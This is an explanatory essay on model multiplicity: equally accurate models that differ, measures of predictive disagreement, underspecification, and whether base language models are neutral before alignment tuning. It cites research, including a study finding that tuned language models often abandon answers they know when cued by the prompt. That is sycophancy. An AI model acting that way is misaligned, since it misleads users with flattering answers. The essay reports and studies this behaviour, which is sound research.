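# Model multiplicity and the idea of a value-neutral, most accurate model

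## The claim that the most accurate model is neutral

Model multiplicity occurs in machine learning, where programs derive their rules from examples, when several models are equally accurate on a task but differ in their predictions or inner workings. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) named the phenomenon in *Model Multiplicity*. Banks, hospitals and courts use such programs to make predictions about people, and the standard reason for choosing one program over another is that it is more accurate. Multiplicity casts doubt on whether this choice is as morally and politically neutral as it seems, because a developer with several equally accurate models has to choose between them on some other ground. The dispute now extends to language models, where some critics hold that companies take a neutral record of human writing and change it to fit their own norms.

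### How a lender trains and chooses a model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, meaning fail to repay. It has records of 100,000 past loans, each listing facts about the borrower (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and whether the borrower repaid. A model here is a procedure that takes the facts about an applicant and returns a prediction. One of the simplest models multiplies each fact by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. The multipliers are called weights, and training is the search for good ones.

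The loss function measures a model's performance by scoring how bad each error is. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower defaulted and the model had put the chance of default at 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the model had put it at 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30. The training program adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training set, which is the part of the records the lender uses for training.

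A model with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training records and then do badly on new applicants. The lender therefore keeps some loans, say 20,000, out of the training data and tests the model on those. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, described this check as putting the same case into two boxes, nature's and the model's, and comparing the outputs. Accuracy, in the simplest sense, is the share of predictions that are correct. If the lender treats every probability above 0.5 as a prediction of default, and the model is right about 18,000 of the 20,000 test loans, its accuracy is 90%. Black and colleagues point out that this is only an estimate, since nobody can measure accuracy over everyone who might apply.

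Chance also affects the final model. A neural network, a model that chains many layers of weighted sums, starts training from random weights and usually goes through the records in random order. Both depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The same seed reproduces the same run, while another seed changes the starting weights and usually the final ones. No fact about borrowers makes one seed better than another.

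In practice the lender's developers train many candidate models, varying the inputs, model type, settings and seeds, and deploy the one with the best test score. (Careful teams compare candidates on a third portion of the records and save the test set for a final check.) Black and colleagues say accuracy is typically the main or only criterion at this step. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical decisions, likewise says that developers usually deploy a single model and commonly don't consider the others that did equally well.

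### How developers make a language model

A language model predicts text, and its developers train it in two stages. In base training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of writing. The loss, as in the lender's case, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but often fails to answer a question. Alignment tuning then trains the model on demonstrations, preferences or rewards to shape how it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and computer code, then 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, then long documents.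 Tuning used worked examples of good answers, pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as correct solutions. For the larger version, base training took about 47 days and tuning about 9. The stages are not sharply separated, because the team deliberately put instruction data into the later part of base training to prepare the model for tuning. Commercial developers disclose less, but the outline is similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training on filtered data and then tuning towards the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution.

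### Two forms of the claim

The first form of the claim is that the most accurate classifier is neutral and that any correction for fairness adds values to it. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "will default" and "will repay". The second form is that a base language model is neutral and that alignment tuning distorts it.

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, separates three readings of the idea that an algorithm is free of values. The crudest is that human values play no part anywhere. This is plainly false, because social patterns, including past injustices, shape the records from which the program learns. The second is that the engineers accept the records as they are and in fact design without regard to values. The third is that an ideal engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could do so in principle. Someone who defends the most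 accurate classifier as neutral can give up the crudest reading and still argue that a lender who only reduces error adds no preference of its own, even if the records carry an unjust history.

This defender has some mathematical support. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected error for a fixed population, target, set of inputs and loss function. Black and colleagues, who reject the claim, grant that this predictor is in general unique. They also prove that a model whose error approaches the minimum must approach this predictor, provided that outcomes are more predictable than coin flips. Each gain in accuracy can therefore seem to bring a model closer to the one correct answer. Black and colleagues reply that models used in practice stay far enough from the optimum that they can still disagree substantially.

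Economists offer a different reason. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for keeping prediction and decision apart. The lender first predicts repayment as accurately as it can from all available information. Only then does it decide, accepting an applicant with characteristics x from group g if

E[ω | g, x] > t(g),

where ω is the outcome of interest (here, repayment) and t(g) is a threshold that may differ between groups. Society's preferences about who should get loans enter through the thresholds, where people can see and contest them. Gans reports a result by Rambachan and colleagues that, under reasonable conditions, accurate prediction with the best thresholds can reproduce whatever a fairness-constrained model achieves and may improve on it. So Gans has no quarrel with fairness, only with building it into the predictor. For this particular lender the proposal has a legal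 snag, because US law, as Black and colleagues note, forbids creditors to consider race, sex and several other characteristics. It also takes for granted that there is one most accurate prediction to hand to whoever sets the thresholds. If several predictors tie, someone still has to pick one first.

The claim about language models is attractive because a base model learns from what people happened to write, while tuning is the step at which a company openly sets out to instil norms. Some experiments seem to fit the claim, including those in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), though Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive. Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models showed no such lean, but about 42% of their responses were unusable, and the software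 that matched responses to test answers agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time for base models, against 93% for chat models. Rozado also allows that a lean from the training text might surface only after tuning, even if the tuning itself is politically neutral. The models are also old, since the tests ran in the winter of 2023–24.

Newer measurements give firmer grounds for suspecting tuning, and they concern the quality of answers more than their politics:

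- **Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 80% probability, about 80% are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that tuning harms this even when accuracy improves.
- **Sycophancy and similar biases.** *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) counted how often a cue in the prompt made a model abandon an answer that it knew. Between the base model and the version tuned on demonstrations, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. Four of the five base models in the study almost never gave way to such cues, with a base model from the Qwen family as the exception.
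- **Variety.** *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews a run of studies in which tuned models produce less varied text than base models.

Worry about distortion carries political weight as well, now that US government rules ask for neutral AI.

None of these findings shows that the base model was neutral. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a base model already had a partisan direction, a consistent pattern of internal activity linked to party politics. Tuning left the pattern in place but reduced its influence on the output, so that model's neutral-looking behaviour came from the tuning.

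### The argument from multiplicity

Opponents of the claim can put their case in six steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. For many prediction tasks, several equally accurate models differ in how they treat individuals, groups or new situations.
2. Accuracy therefore does not select one of them.
3. Something else does.
4. That something involves values.
5. A base language model is in the same position: its developers could have made others that predict text equally well and differ in what they write.
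6. So alignment tuning does not distort a neutral original.

Premise 1 is empirical, and statisticians have known of cases for decades. Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error rate, and researchers now call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened.

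Breiman's simplest case was a formula that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the resulting formulas come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three example formulas, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician who finds a well-fitting model therefore cannot tell whether it generated the data.

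Two of the lender's models with 90% accuracy each get 2,000 of the 20,000 test loans wrong. They could disagree on anywhere from none of the loans, if they make the same errors, to 4,000, if their errors don't overlap. How much real models disagree has to be measured, and it may change as models improve. Black and colleagues expect more disagreement where extra accuracy comes from extra complexity, whereas *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found less disagreement among higher-capacity models that were also more accurate.

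Premise 2 is conceptual and follows from premise 1 once it is clear what counts as a tie. Two scores are almost never identical, but a small difference can still be a tie, so taking the higher score does not always identify the more accurate model. With 20,000 test loans and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the score is about 0.2 percentage points. A lead much smaller than that is poor evidence that a model will be more accurate on next year's applicants. Black and colleagues treat 97.8989% and 97.8990% as the same accuracy for practical purposes, but add that the size of a negligible gap may depend on the use.

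Premise 3, that something other than accuracy determines which model is used, is almost trivially true, since the lender has to use some model or combination of models. We can only find out what that something is by looking at how developers work. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Adding a term to the training formula to make outcomes fairer is an intentional choice, adopting a popular type of network without asking whether it suits the task is a conventional one, and picking a random seed is an arbitrary one. They add that most real choices mix the three.

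The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the dispute over it is mainly conceptual. A value judgement is a choice that someone makes or justifies by what they consider good, fair or important, and not only by what is likely to be true. Johnson argues that any finite body of data fits more than one conclusion, so every method of learning from data needs further assumptions, and that social and political values cannot be kept out of those assumptions. The traditional reply is that the assumptions are necessary but can be chosen for epistemic reasons alone, meaning reasons that concern finding the truth. A lender who breaks a tie by choosing the simpler model, expecting it to be more accurate for new applicants, can claim to have such a reason, but one who lets the random seed decide has no reason to prefer the model it selects. That random selection is not obviously a value judgement, although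 the decision to leave someone's loan to chance may well be one.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the claim about classifiers is already doubtful. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kim, who argues that without one correct model there is no clear baseline for a less discriminatory choice to depart from. Premise 5 extends this reasoning to language models, and it is partly empirical and partly conceptual. Researchers can measure whether base models with equal loss differ in their politics or manners. They can also study how developers select the text, as when Ettinger and colleagues repeat documents that they rate as higher in quality. The conceptual part is the comparison between classifiers and language models. The lender's model is accurate about who repays, but a base model is accurate about what people write, and anyone who infers that it is therefore neutral about the subjects they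 write on needs a further argument.

The conclusion in step 6 is only the conceptual claim that there was no neutral original. It does not imply that tuning is harmless. Someone who accepts every premise can still hold that a tuned model with worse calibration than its base model is worse in that respect.

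## Equally accurate models that disagree

Premise 1 of the argument from multiplicity is that equally accurate models treat people differently. To test it, researchers need a rule for which models count as equally accurate, a way to find those models, and a measure of how much they differ. They have chosen each of these differently, so their figures vary.

### The Rashomon set

A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose measured error is within a small margin of the best one's. Let L(h) be the average loss of model h on a data set S, let H be the class of models under consideration, and let h₀ be a baseline, usually the best model found. For a margin ε, the Rashomon set is

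R = {h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}.

Suppose the lender measures loss as the share of wrong predictions, its best model is wrong on 10% of loans, and ε is 0.01. The set then contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 11% of loans.

The lender has to choose every part of this definition. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes the margin as dependent on the application. The model class matters just as much, since the near-best decision trees are not the near-best linear formulas. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) warn that any figure for disagreement holds only for the chosen model class. They add that developers often choose a class partly for other reasons, such as being able to read the model.

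The amount of disagreement among near-best models also depends on the performance measure used to select them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) looked at risk predictions in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Disagreement varied considerably depending on whether the models were selected for near-best training loss, ranking of cases or calibration.

Some researchers measure error on the training records and others on held-out ones. Ganesh and colleagues object to fixing a single prepared data set, because that hides the choices developers make when they collect and clean records. They prefer to call two models tied if the gap between them is small enough on every performance measure the developer cares about, whatever data or model type produced them. Under this definition, adding a measure can reduce the number of ties but never increase it.

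### Same predictions, different workings

Black and colleagues distinguish predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case, from procedural multiplicity, where they differ in how they reach their predictions. They cite two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions on every case, even though one relies on gender and the other on income and tax payments, according to explanations of the models.

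Models that make different predictions must work differently, but models that work differently can make the same predictions for everyone in a lender's records. If two models draw the line between "will default" and "will repay" in different places, they would classify at least one possible applicant differently. If the records contain no such applicant, the difference won't show until one applies.

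Differences in how models work are also harder to establish than differences in what they predict. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares pairs of models that predict the same class for the same input, using feature attributions, which are after-the-fact estimates of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Most of the measurements concern predictions, which can be compared without such interpretation.

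### How far two models can disagree

With yes-or-no predictions, two models that give opposite answers cannot both be wrong or both be right. Every disagreement is therefore an error by exactly one of them. Let the error rates be e₁ and e₂, and let b be the share of cases on which both models are wrong. The share on which they disagree is

d = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Two models that make yes-or-no predictions disagree most often when they have no errors in common, so the share of cases they disagree on is at most the sum of their error rates. If each model is 90% accurate on the same 1,000 applicants, they can disagree about at most 200 of them. If 60 of each model's 100 errors are on the same applicants, they disagree about 80.

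Black and colleagues prove that the limit is 2e for models with the same error rate e, and show that models can come arbitrarily close to it. In their example, each of k models is wrong on one case of its own and right on all the others. Two models drawn at random then disagree on 2e(1 − 1/k) of the cases, where the factor 1 − 1/k allows for drawing the same model twice. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, show that no model in a Rashomon set can differ from the baseline on more than 2e₀ + ε of the cases, where e₀ is the baseline's error. For the lender, this limit is 21%.

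The limit on how often two equally accurate models can disagree depends heavily on how predictable the outcome is. At 99% accuracy, they can disagree about at most 2% of people. At 65% accuracy, which is common when predicting what someone will do over several years, they could disagree about as many as 70%. Actual disagreement stays far below the limit if the same people are hard for every model to predict, because the models' errors then overlap.

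### Measuring disagreement across a whole set

Marx and colleagues illustrate their measures with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. There are four groups of 25 people, one for each combination of features, and the outcome is positive for people with exactly one of the features and negative for everyone else. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, cannot classify all four groups correctly. Four such classifiers each get three groups right, for an accuracy of 75%, and each misclassifies a different group.

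*Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer swapped the baseline for another model in the set. Any two of the four classifiers differ on two groups, so the discrepancy is 50%, which is the limit of 2 × 25%. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. In the example it is 100%, because whichever classifier is the baseline, at least one other contradicts it on each group. Ambiguity combines changes from different models, so it can be far larger than discrepancy, and no single swap would change all 100 predictions. The data set with the highest discrepancy also need not have the highest ambiguity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports the highest discrepancy for an arrest data set and the highest ambiguity for one on sleep apnoea.

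One weakness of ambiguity is that it counts a person even if only one model in a million disagrees with the others. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore compute a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models whose prediction for that person is in the minority. They count only people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level. In the example, everyone has a conflict ratio of 1/4.

*Self-consistency* is the probability that two models drawn at random from the set give the same person the same prediction. Cooper and colleagues introduced it for models trained on different samples, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) extended it to any finite set of models. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. In the example, r is 1 and K is 4, so three of the six pairs disagree and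 self-consistency is 0.5. If seven of ten models would approve an applicant, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree and self-consistency is about 0.53.

Singh and Castillo also prove how low the average over all people can go. The worst case arises when errors are spread as evenly as possible. If each person is misjudged by μ models on average, and μ is a whole number, the minimum is

1 − μ(K − μ) / [K(K − 1)/2].

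A fractional μ adds a small correction. For ten models that are each 90% accurate, μ is 1 and the minimum is 1 − 9/45, or 0.8.

Everything so far counts yes-or-no answers, but most models first produce a probability. If one model puts the chance of default at 0.49 and another at 0.51, they give opposite decisions from almost the same forecast. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, argue that counting decisions can therefore exaggerate multiplicity, and they propose a measure of how widely the probabilities for one person are spread:

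capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of [min over q of Σ w(h) · D(h(x) ‖ q)].

Here h(x) is the forecast of model h for person x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. For any weights w on the models, q is the compromise forecast that is closest to the models' forecasts on average. The formula uses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible. The formula's value ranges from 1, when all models give the same forecast, to the number of possible outcomes.

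For forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the best compromise is 0.5, the distance is about 0.0003 bits, and the capacity is about 1.0002. For forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.53 bits and the capacity is about 1.44. Only forecasts of 0 and 1 reach the maximum capacity of 2. Hsu and Calmon concede that the capacity can look small even when the forecasts are far apart, and they recommend reporting disagreement in both forecasts and decisions.

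### Finding the models

For linear classifiers, researchers can compute ambiguity and discrepancy exactly without listing every model in the set. Marx and colleagues did this with integer programming, a method that finds a provably best solution. To compute discrepancy, they find the classifier within the margin that disagrees most with the baseline. To compute ambiguity, they find, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. If this classifier's error is within the margin, the person counts as ambiguous.

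Researchers can enumerate all the good models in some simple classes. A rule list is a short chain of if-then rules, and in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) enumerated every good one with up to three rules. With a margin of 15 percentage points, they found 23,354 lists in about 1,000 seconds, while an earlier method found 40 before reaching its 6,000-second time limit. TreeFARMS, an algorithm by Xin and colleagues, does the same for sparse decision trees, which make predictions through a few yes-or-no questions. An enumeration is complete only for one model class and one fixed data set, and it counts every model equally, including those that no ordinary training run would produce.

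For everything else, the usual method is to train many models and keep the good ones. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared this method with TreeFARMS on records related to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. TreeFARMS found more than two million trees within a margin of 0.05, with an ambiguity of 52%, while only 500 retrained trees gave 48%. Retraining can underestimate ambiguity but not overestimate it, because each added model either contradicts the baseline on someone new or leaves the ambiguity unchanged.

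An estimate of how much equally accurate models disagree depends more on how the models are retrained than on how many there are. Frohnapfel and colleagues used artificial data in which half the test cases had outcomes as random as a coin flip. They trained 10,000 trees on one shared sample, varying only settings and seeds. The trees behaved alike even on the random cases, so the estimate of disagreement was far too low. Just 200 trees trained on random resamples of the data came much closer to the true level. A lender who changes only the random seed will therefore probably find too little disagreement.

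The same problem arises with neural networks, whose Rashomon sets are far too large to enumerate. Hsu and Calmon trained 100 networks from different starting weights. They also took a trained network and, for one person at a time, adjusted its weights to push the forecast towards each outcome until the loss went outside the margin. This search found a wider spread of forecasts than changing the starting weights did, though they note that it may still understate the true spread. It also takes a lot of computation. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, doubt that a firm such as the recruitment company HireVue could train enough of its large models to capture multiplicity, and add that collecting new data for each model may also cost too much.

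Integer programming and direct search show whether some acceptable model would change a person's result, while retraining estimates how often a developer's ordinary procedure would change it. An applicant looking for grounds to complain may care only whether such a model exists, but a lender who wants to know how much its choice of seed affected results needs the estimate from retraining.

### How much disagreement researchers have found

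The most detailed recent measurement comes from Singh and Castillo's study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Its scores are used in decisions on parole and sentence conditions. Their data covered 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, each with 43 features from the prisoner's last evaluation. They counted a person as reoffending if a new crime within five years of release led to another prison term. The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

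The models were scoring rules, which are linear classifiers with whole-number weights. Singh and Castillo required that a worse value on any feature never lower the score. They first ran an optimiser from ten random seeds to find accurate rules, then searched near each one for rules with smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a margin of 0.01, this gave 78 rules.

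Two rules drawn at random agreed on a randomly chosen person from the test set 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 rules. The rules mostly disagreed about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Yet their weights on the same features varied widely, so there was much more procedural than predictive multiplicity. The 91% agreement was also far above the theoretical minimum. The accurate rules from the first step were wrong on about 35% of the test set, and the formula gives a minimum of about 54% for 78 models with that error rate.

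Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to overlap in the rules' errors. They suggest that their extra requirements contributed, because earlier studies had restricted their sets of models by accuracy alone. They acknowledge that the result covers one prison system and one simple class of models, and that it describes only the rules their search happened to return. They did not test whether some other acceptable rule could reverse a given person's prediction. Their search looked for small gaps between groups, so a search for disagreement would probably find more of it.

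Older studies, nearly all on the COMPAS records, reported results that sound much worse:

| Study | Models and method | Margin | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Linear classifiers, exact search | 1 point | Discrepancy 17%, ambiguity 44% |
| Mata and colleagues | Rule lists, full enumeration | 1 point | Discrepancy 11%, ambiguity 29% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | Sparse trees, full enumeration | 5 points, after a penalty for size | Ambiguity 52% |
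| Singh and Castillo (Catalan data) | 78 scoring rules from a search | 1 point | Average pair 9%, about 30% of people without a unanimous prediction |

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 9% in the Catalan study is an average over pairs of models, whereas discrepancy is the worst case among all models in the set. The 78 rules were not unanimous on 30% of people, which is the figure comparable to ambiguity and is about what Mata and colleagues found for rule lists. Replacing one of the 78 rules with another would usually change few predictions, but for almost a third of the people released, the prediction depended on which rule was in use.

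Mata and colleagues present two rule lists that conflict in this way. One predicts reoffending for people with a juvenile felony who now face a felony charge, and for people with no juvenile misdemeanours but more than three prior offences. The other predicts it for men with any juvenile crime, and for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. The first is 62.5% accurate and the second 60.9%, and they give different predictions for 32.5% of the people. However, the 1.6-point gap may be too large for the two to count as equally accurate.

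### Whether the margin creates the disagreement

Critics can fairly object that some experiments manufacture multiplicity by setting wide margins. Ambiguity can only grow as the margin widens, and a wide enough margin admits models that are simply worse. In an experiment on US employment data by Frohnapfel and colleagues, the best tree was 77.6% accurate and the margin was 10 percentage points, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy qualified. With 7,000 test cases, the standard error of the best tree's accuracy is about 0.5 points, so a 10-point gap is a real difference. (They were comparing ways of generating models, for which a wide margin does less harm.) A developer who picks the worse tree from such a set is giving up accuracy for something else, rather than choosing between equally accurate models.

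The natural remedy is to make the margin no wider than the statistical noise. Marx and colleagues recommend a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment, for example by computing confidence intervals from resampled data. Hsu and Calmon note that such a margin usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. A lender with four times as many test loans could therefore halve its margin.

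The noise also depends on how often the models disagree. When two models are tested on the same n cases, only the cases on which they disagree can make their scores differ. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on a share d of the cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n). With 1,000 applicants, that is 0.4 percentage points for models that disagree on 2% of cases and 1.4 points for models that disagree on 20%. So the pairs of models that treat people most differently are also the hardest to rank by accuracy.

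By this standard, the 1-point margin used in most of the studies is defensible, if not strict. The COMPAS file that Frohnapfel and colleagues used has 6,907 people. If two models disagree about 17% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.5 points, so a 1-point gap is roughly two standard errors. In the Catalan test set, with 1,881 people and 9% disagreement, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The 52% ambiguity figure uses a 5-point margin, which is much weaker evidence that the models are tied.

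Some disagreement remains even with a margin of zero. The four classifiers in the 100-person example have exactly the same accuracy. Adding more people of the same kind would not break the tie, but using a different class of models would. A majority vote of the four, which is not a linear classifier, classifies all 100 people correctly, so the tie results from the decision to use linear classifiers.

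More training data should generally reduce disagreement between models. Black and colleagues prove that two models' expected disagreement is between half and twice their variance, which is how often a model departs from the majority prediction. Variance tends to fall as the training set grows. These findings do not settle whether a single best model would remain with unlimited data. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues cite a proof by Paes and colleagues that some multiplicity is inevitable with the limited data developers have.

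The critic can still argue that if models disagree mostly about people near the cut-off, whose outcomes are close to a coin flip, then multiplicity may just be uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues partly agree. They write that where noise in the world makes an outcome unpredictable, comparing several models adds little to an ordinary estimate of uncertainty. But even with such an estimate, whether an applicant gets a loan still depends on which side of the cut-off the chosen model's forecast falls.

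## Models that pass the same tests and behave differently in use

The disagreements measured so far appear on the lender's own test records. Two models can also agree on nearly all of those records and make different predictions later, for example when the lender starts taking applications from a region where it has never lent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trace many such failures to what they call underspecification (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

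A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure of training and testing, is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on data like its training data. These models form a Rashomon set. They may have different inductive biases, the assumptions by which a learning method goes beyond its data. Let P be the population that supplied the lender's records and Q the one in which the lender uses the model. Two models f₁ and f₂ can then satisfy

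R_P(f₁) ≈ R_P(f₂) but R_Q(f₁) ≠ R_Q(f₂),

where R is the expected error. The pipeline measures only R_P, so something unrelated to Q, such as the random seed, determines which model it returns.

### Underspecification and other failures

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between models on the test data, but underspecification can exist without any such disagreement. Black and colleagues' two credit-scoring models agreed on every case while relying on different facts. They could still disagree about new applicants among whom those facts are no longer correlated.

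A change in the population can also make a model fail, even if nothing in its training was left to chance. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any model with the best possible test score had to use it and would struggle with patients whom no doctor had yet examined. Choosing the wrong target causes a similar problem. If a lender cares about full repayment but trains its models to predict a missed payment in the first year, they will all have the same fault, whatever seed it uses.

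Retraining helps tell these failures apart. If identically trained models all get worse by the same amount in new conditions, the data or the target is probably the cause. If some do well and others badly, the pipeline could have produced a better model but had no way to select it.

### An epidemic with many possible peaks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated epidemic. A standard model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, and the number of infected people changes at the rate

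dI/dt = β · I · S/N − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D.

Growth of 0.3 per day, for instance, fits a disease with β = 1.3 whose patients are infectious for one day as well as it fits one with β = 0.35 whose patients are infectious for 20 days. At the peak of the epidemic, about 3% of the population is infected with the first disease, compared with about 58% with the second.

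D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from this model, so the model contained no error. Their forecasts still had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting program started. More early case counts would hardly have helped. Forecasters work around the problem by using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

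### How D'Amour and colleagues tested real systems

For image recognition, medicine and language, D'Amour and colleagues used one basic design:

1. Train the same pipeline many times on the same data, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score about the same on ordinary held-out data.
3. Apply stress tests, which are evaluations built to probe a behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. A stress test may compare subgroups, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes.
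4. Check whether the models' stress-test results vary widely, whether ordinary test scores predict them, and whether the differences exceed sampling noise.

In image recognition, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, to sort photographs into categories. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies varied little on another stress test, which used photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and produced a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Copies of a larger network, pretrained on far more images, averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the photographs' contrast was altered, their average accuracy was 46.2%, with a standard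 deviation of 1.9 points.

The medical results are more mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on a new type. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras and markedly different calibration on the new one. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to differ in how well they handled different skin types. However, sampling noise could explain the variation in three of the four skin types, and the p-value for the fourth was 0.03. With four comparisons, chance alone would produce a value that low about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

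For language, the researchers pretrained BERT, a model that developers at the time commonly adapted to specific tasks, from five random seeds. They then adapted each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer, and measured how much each model still relied on the sex ratio of occupations in the United States. The correlation between the models' pronoun choices and those ratios ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task. A model could evidently do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

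The problem affects linear models as well as large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different set of genetic variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance on people outside that population varied far more. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

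BERT and ResNet-50 are old, and these figures do not describe current systems. Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models, but also cases in which larger models vary less.

### Why the test set cannot settle the matter

An ordinary test set resembles the training data, so it has few or no cases of the kinds that were rare or absent in training. Suppose 20 of the lender's 20,000 test loans went to farmers. One model predicts 18 of them correctly and another predicts 8, and the two are equally accurate on all other loans. Their overall scores differ by ten loans, or 0.05 percentage points. If the models disagree on 8% of the test loans, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.08/20,000), or 0.2 points, so the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. But if the lender expands into the countryside and farmers become a fifth of its applicants, the gap grows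 to 10 points.

A developer who ran a simple stress test, scoring the farmers separately, would notice the problem. The test would be impossible if the records included no farmers.

Language models can also diverge on rare tokens. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared small language models that differed only in their seed, measuring how far apart their probabilities for the next token were. By the end of training, the models were close on frequent tokens but further apart on rare ones than before training began, even though their predictions of rare tokens had improved almost continuously. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so it can look stable while the models diverge on them.

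In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can get this example right by moving the main auxiliary verb, as English grammar requires, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "The dog that can bark has eaten", where only the grammatical rule yields "Has the dog that can bark eaten?" The training data contained no examples that showed which rule was correct.

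Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per setting, differing only in the seed, and tested them on sentences that separate the rules. In several settings the scores fell into two clusters. Some models scored near 100%, while others scored near 0% because they had learned the other rule.

### The number of models, their predictions and their features

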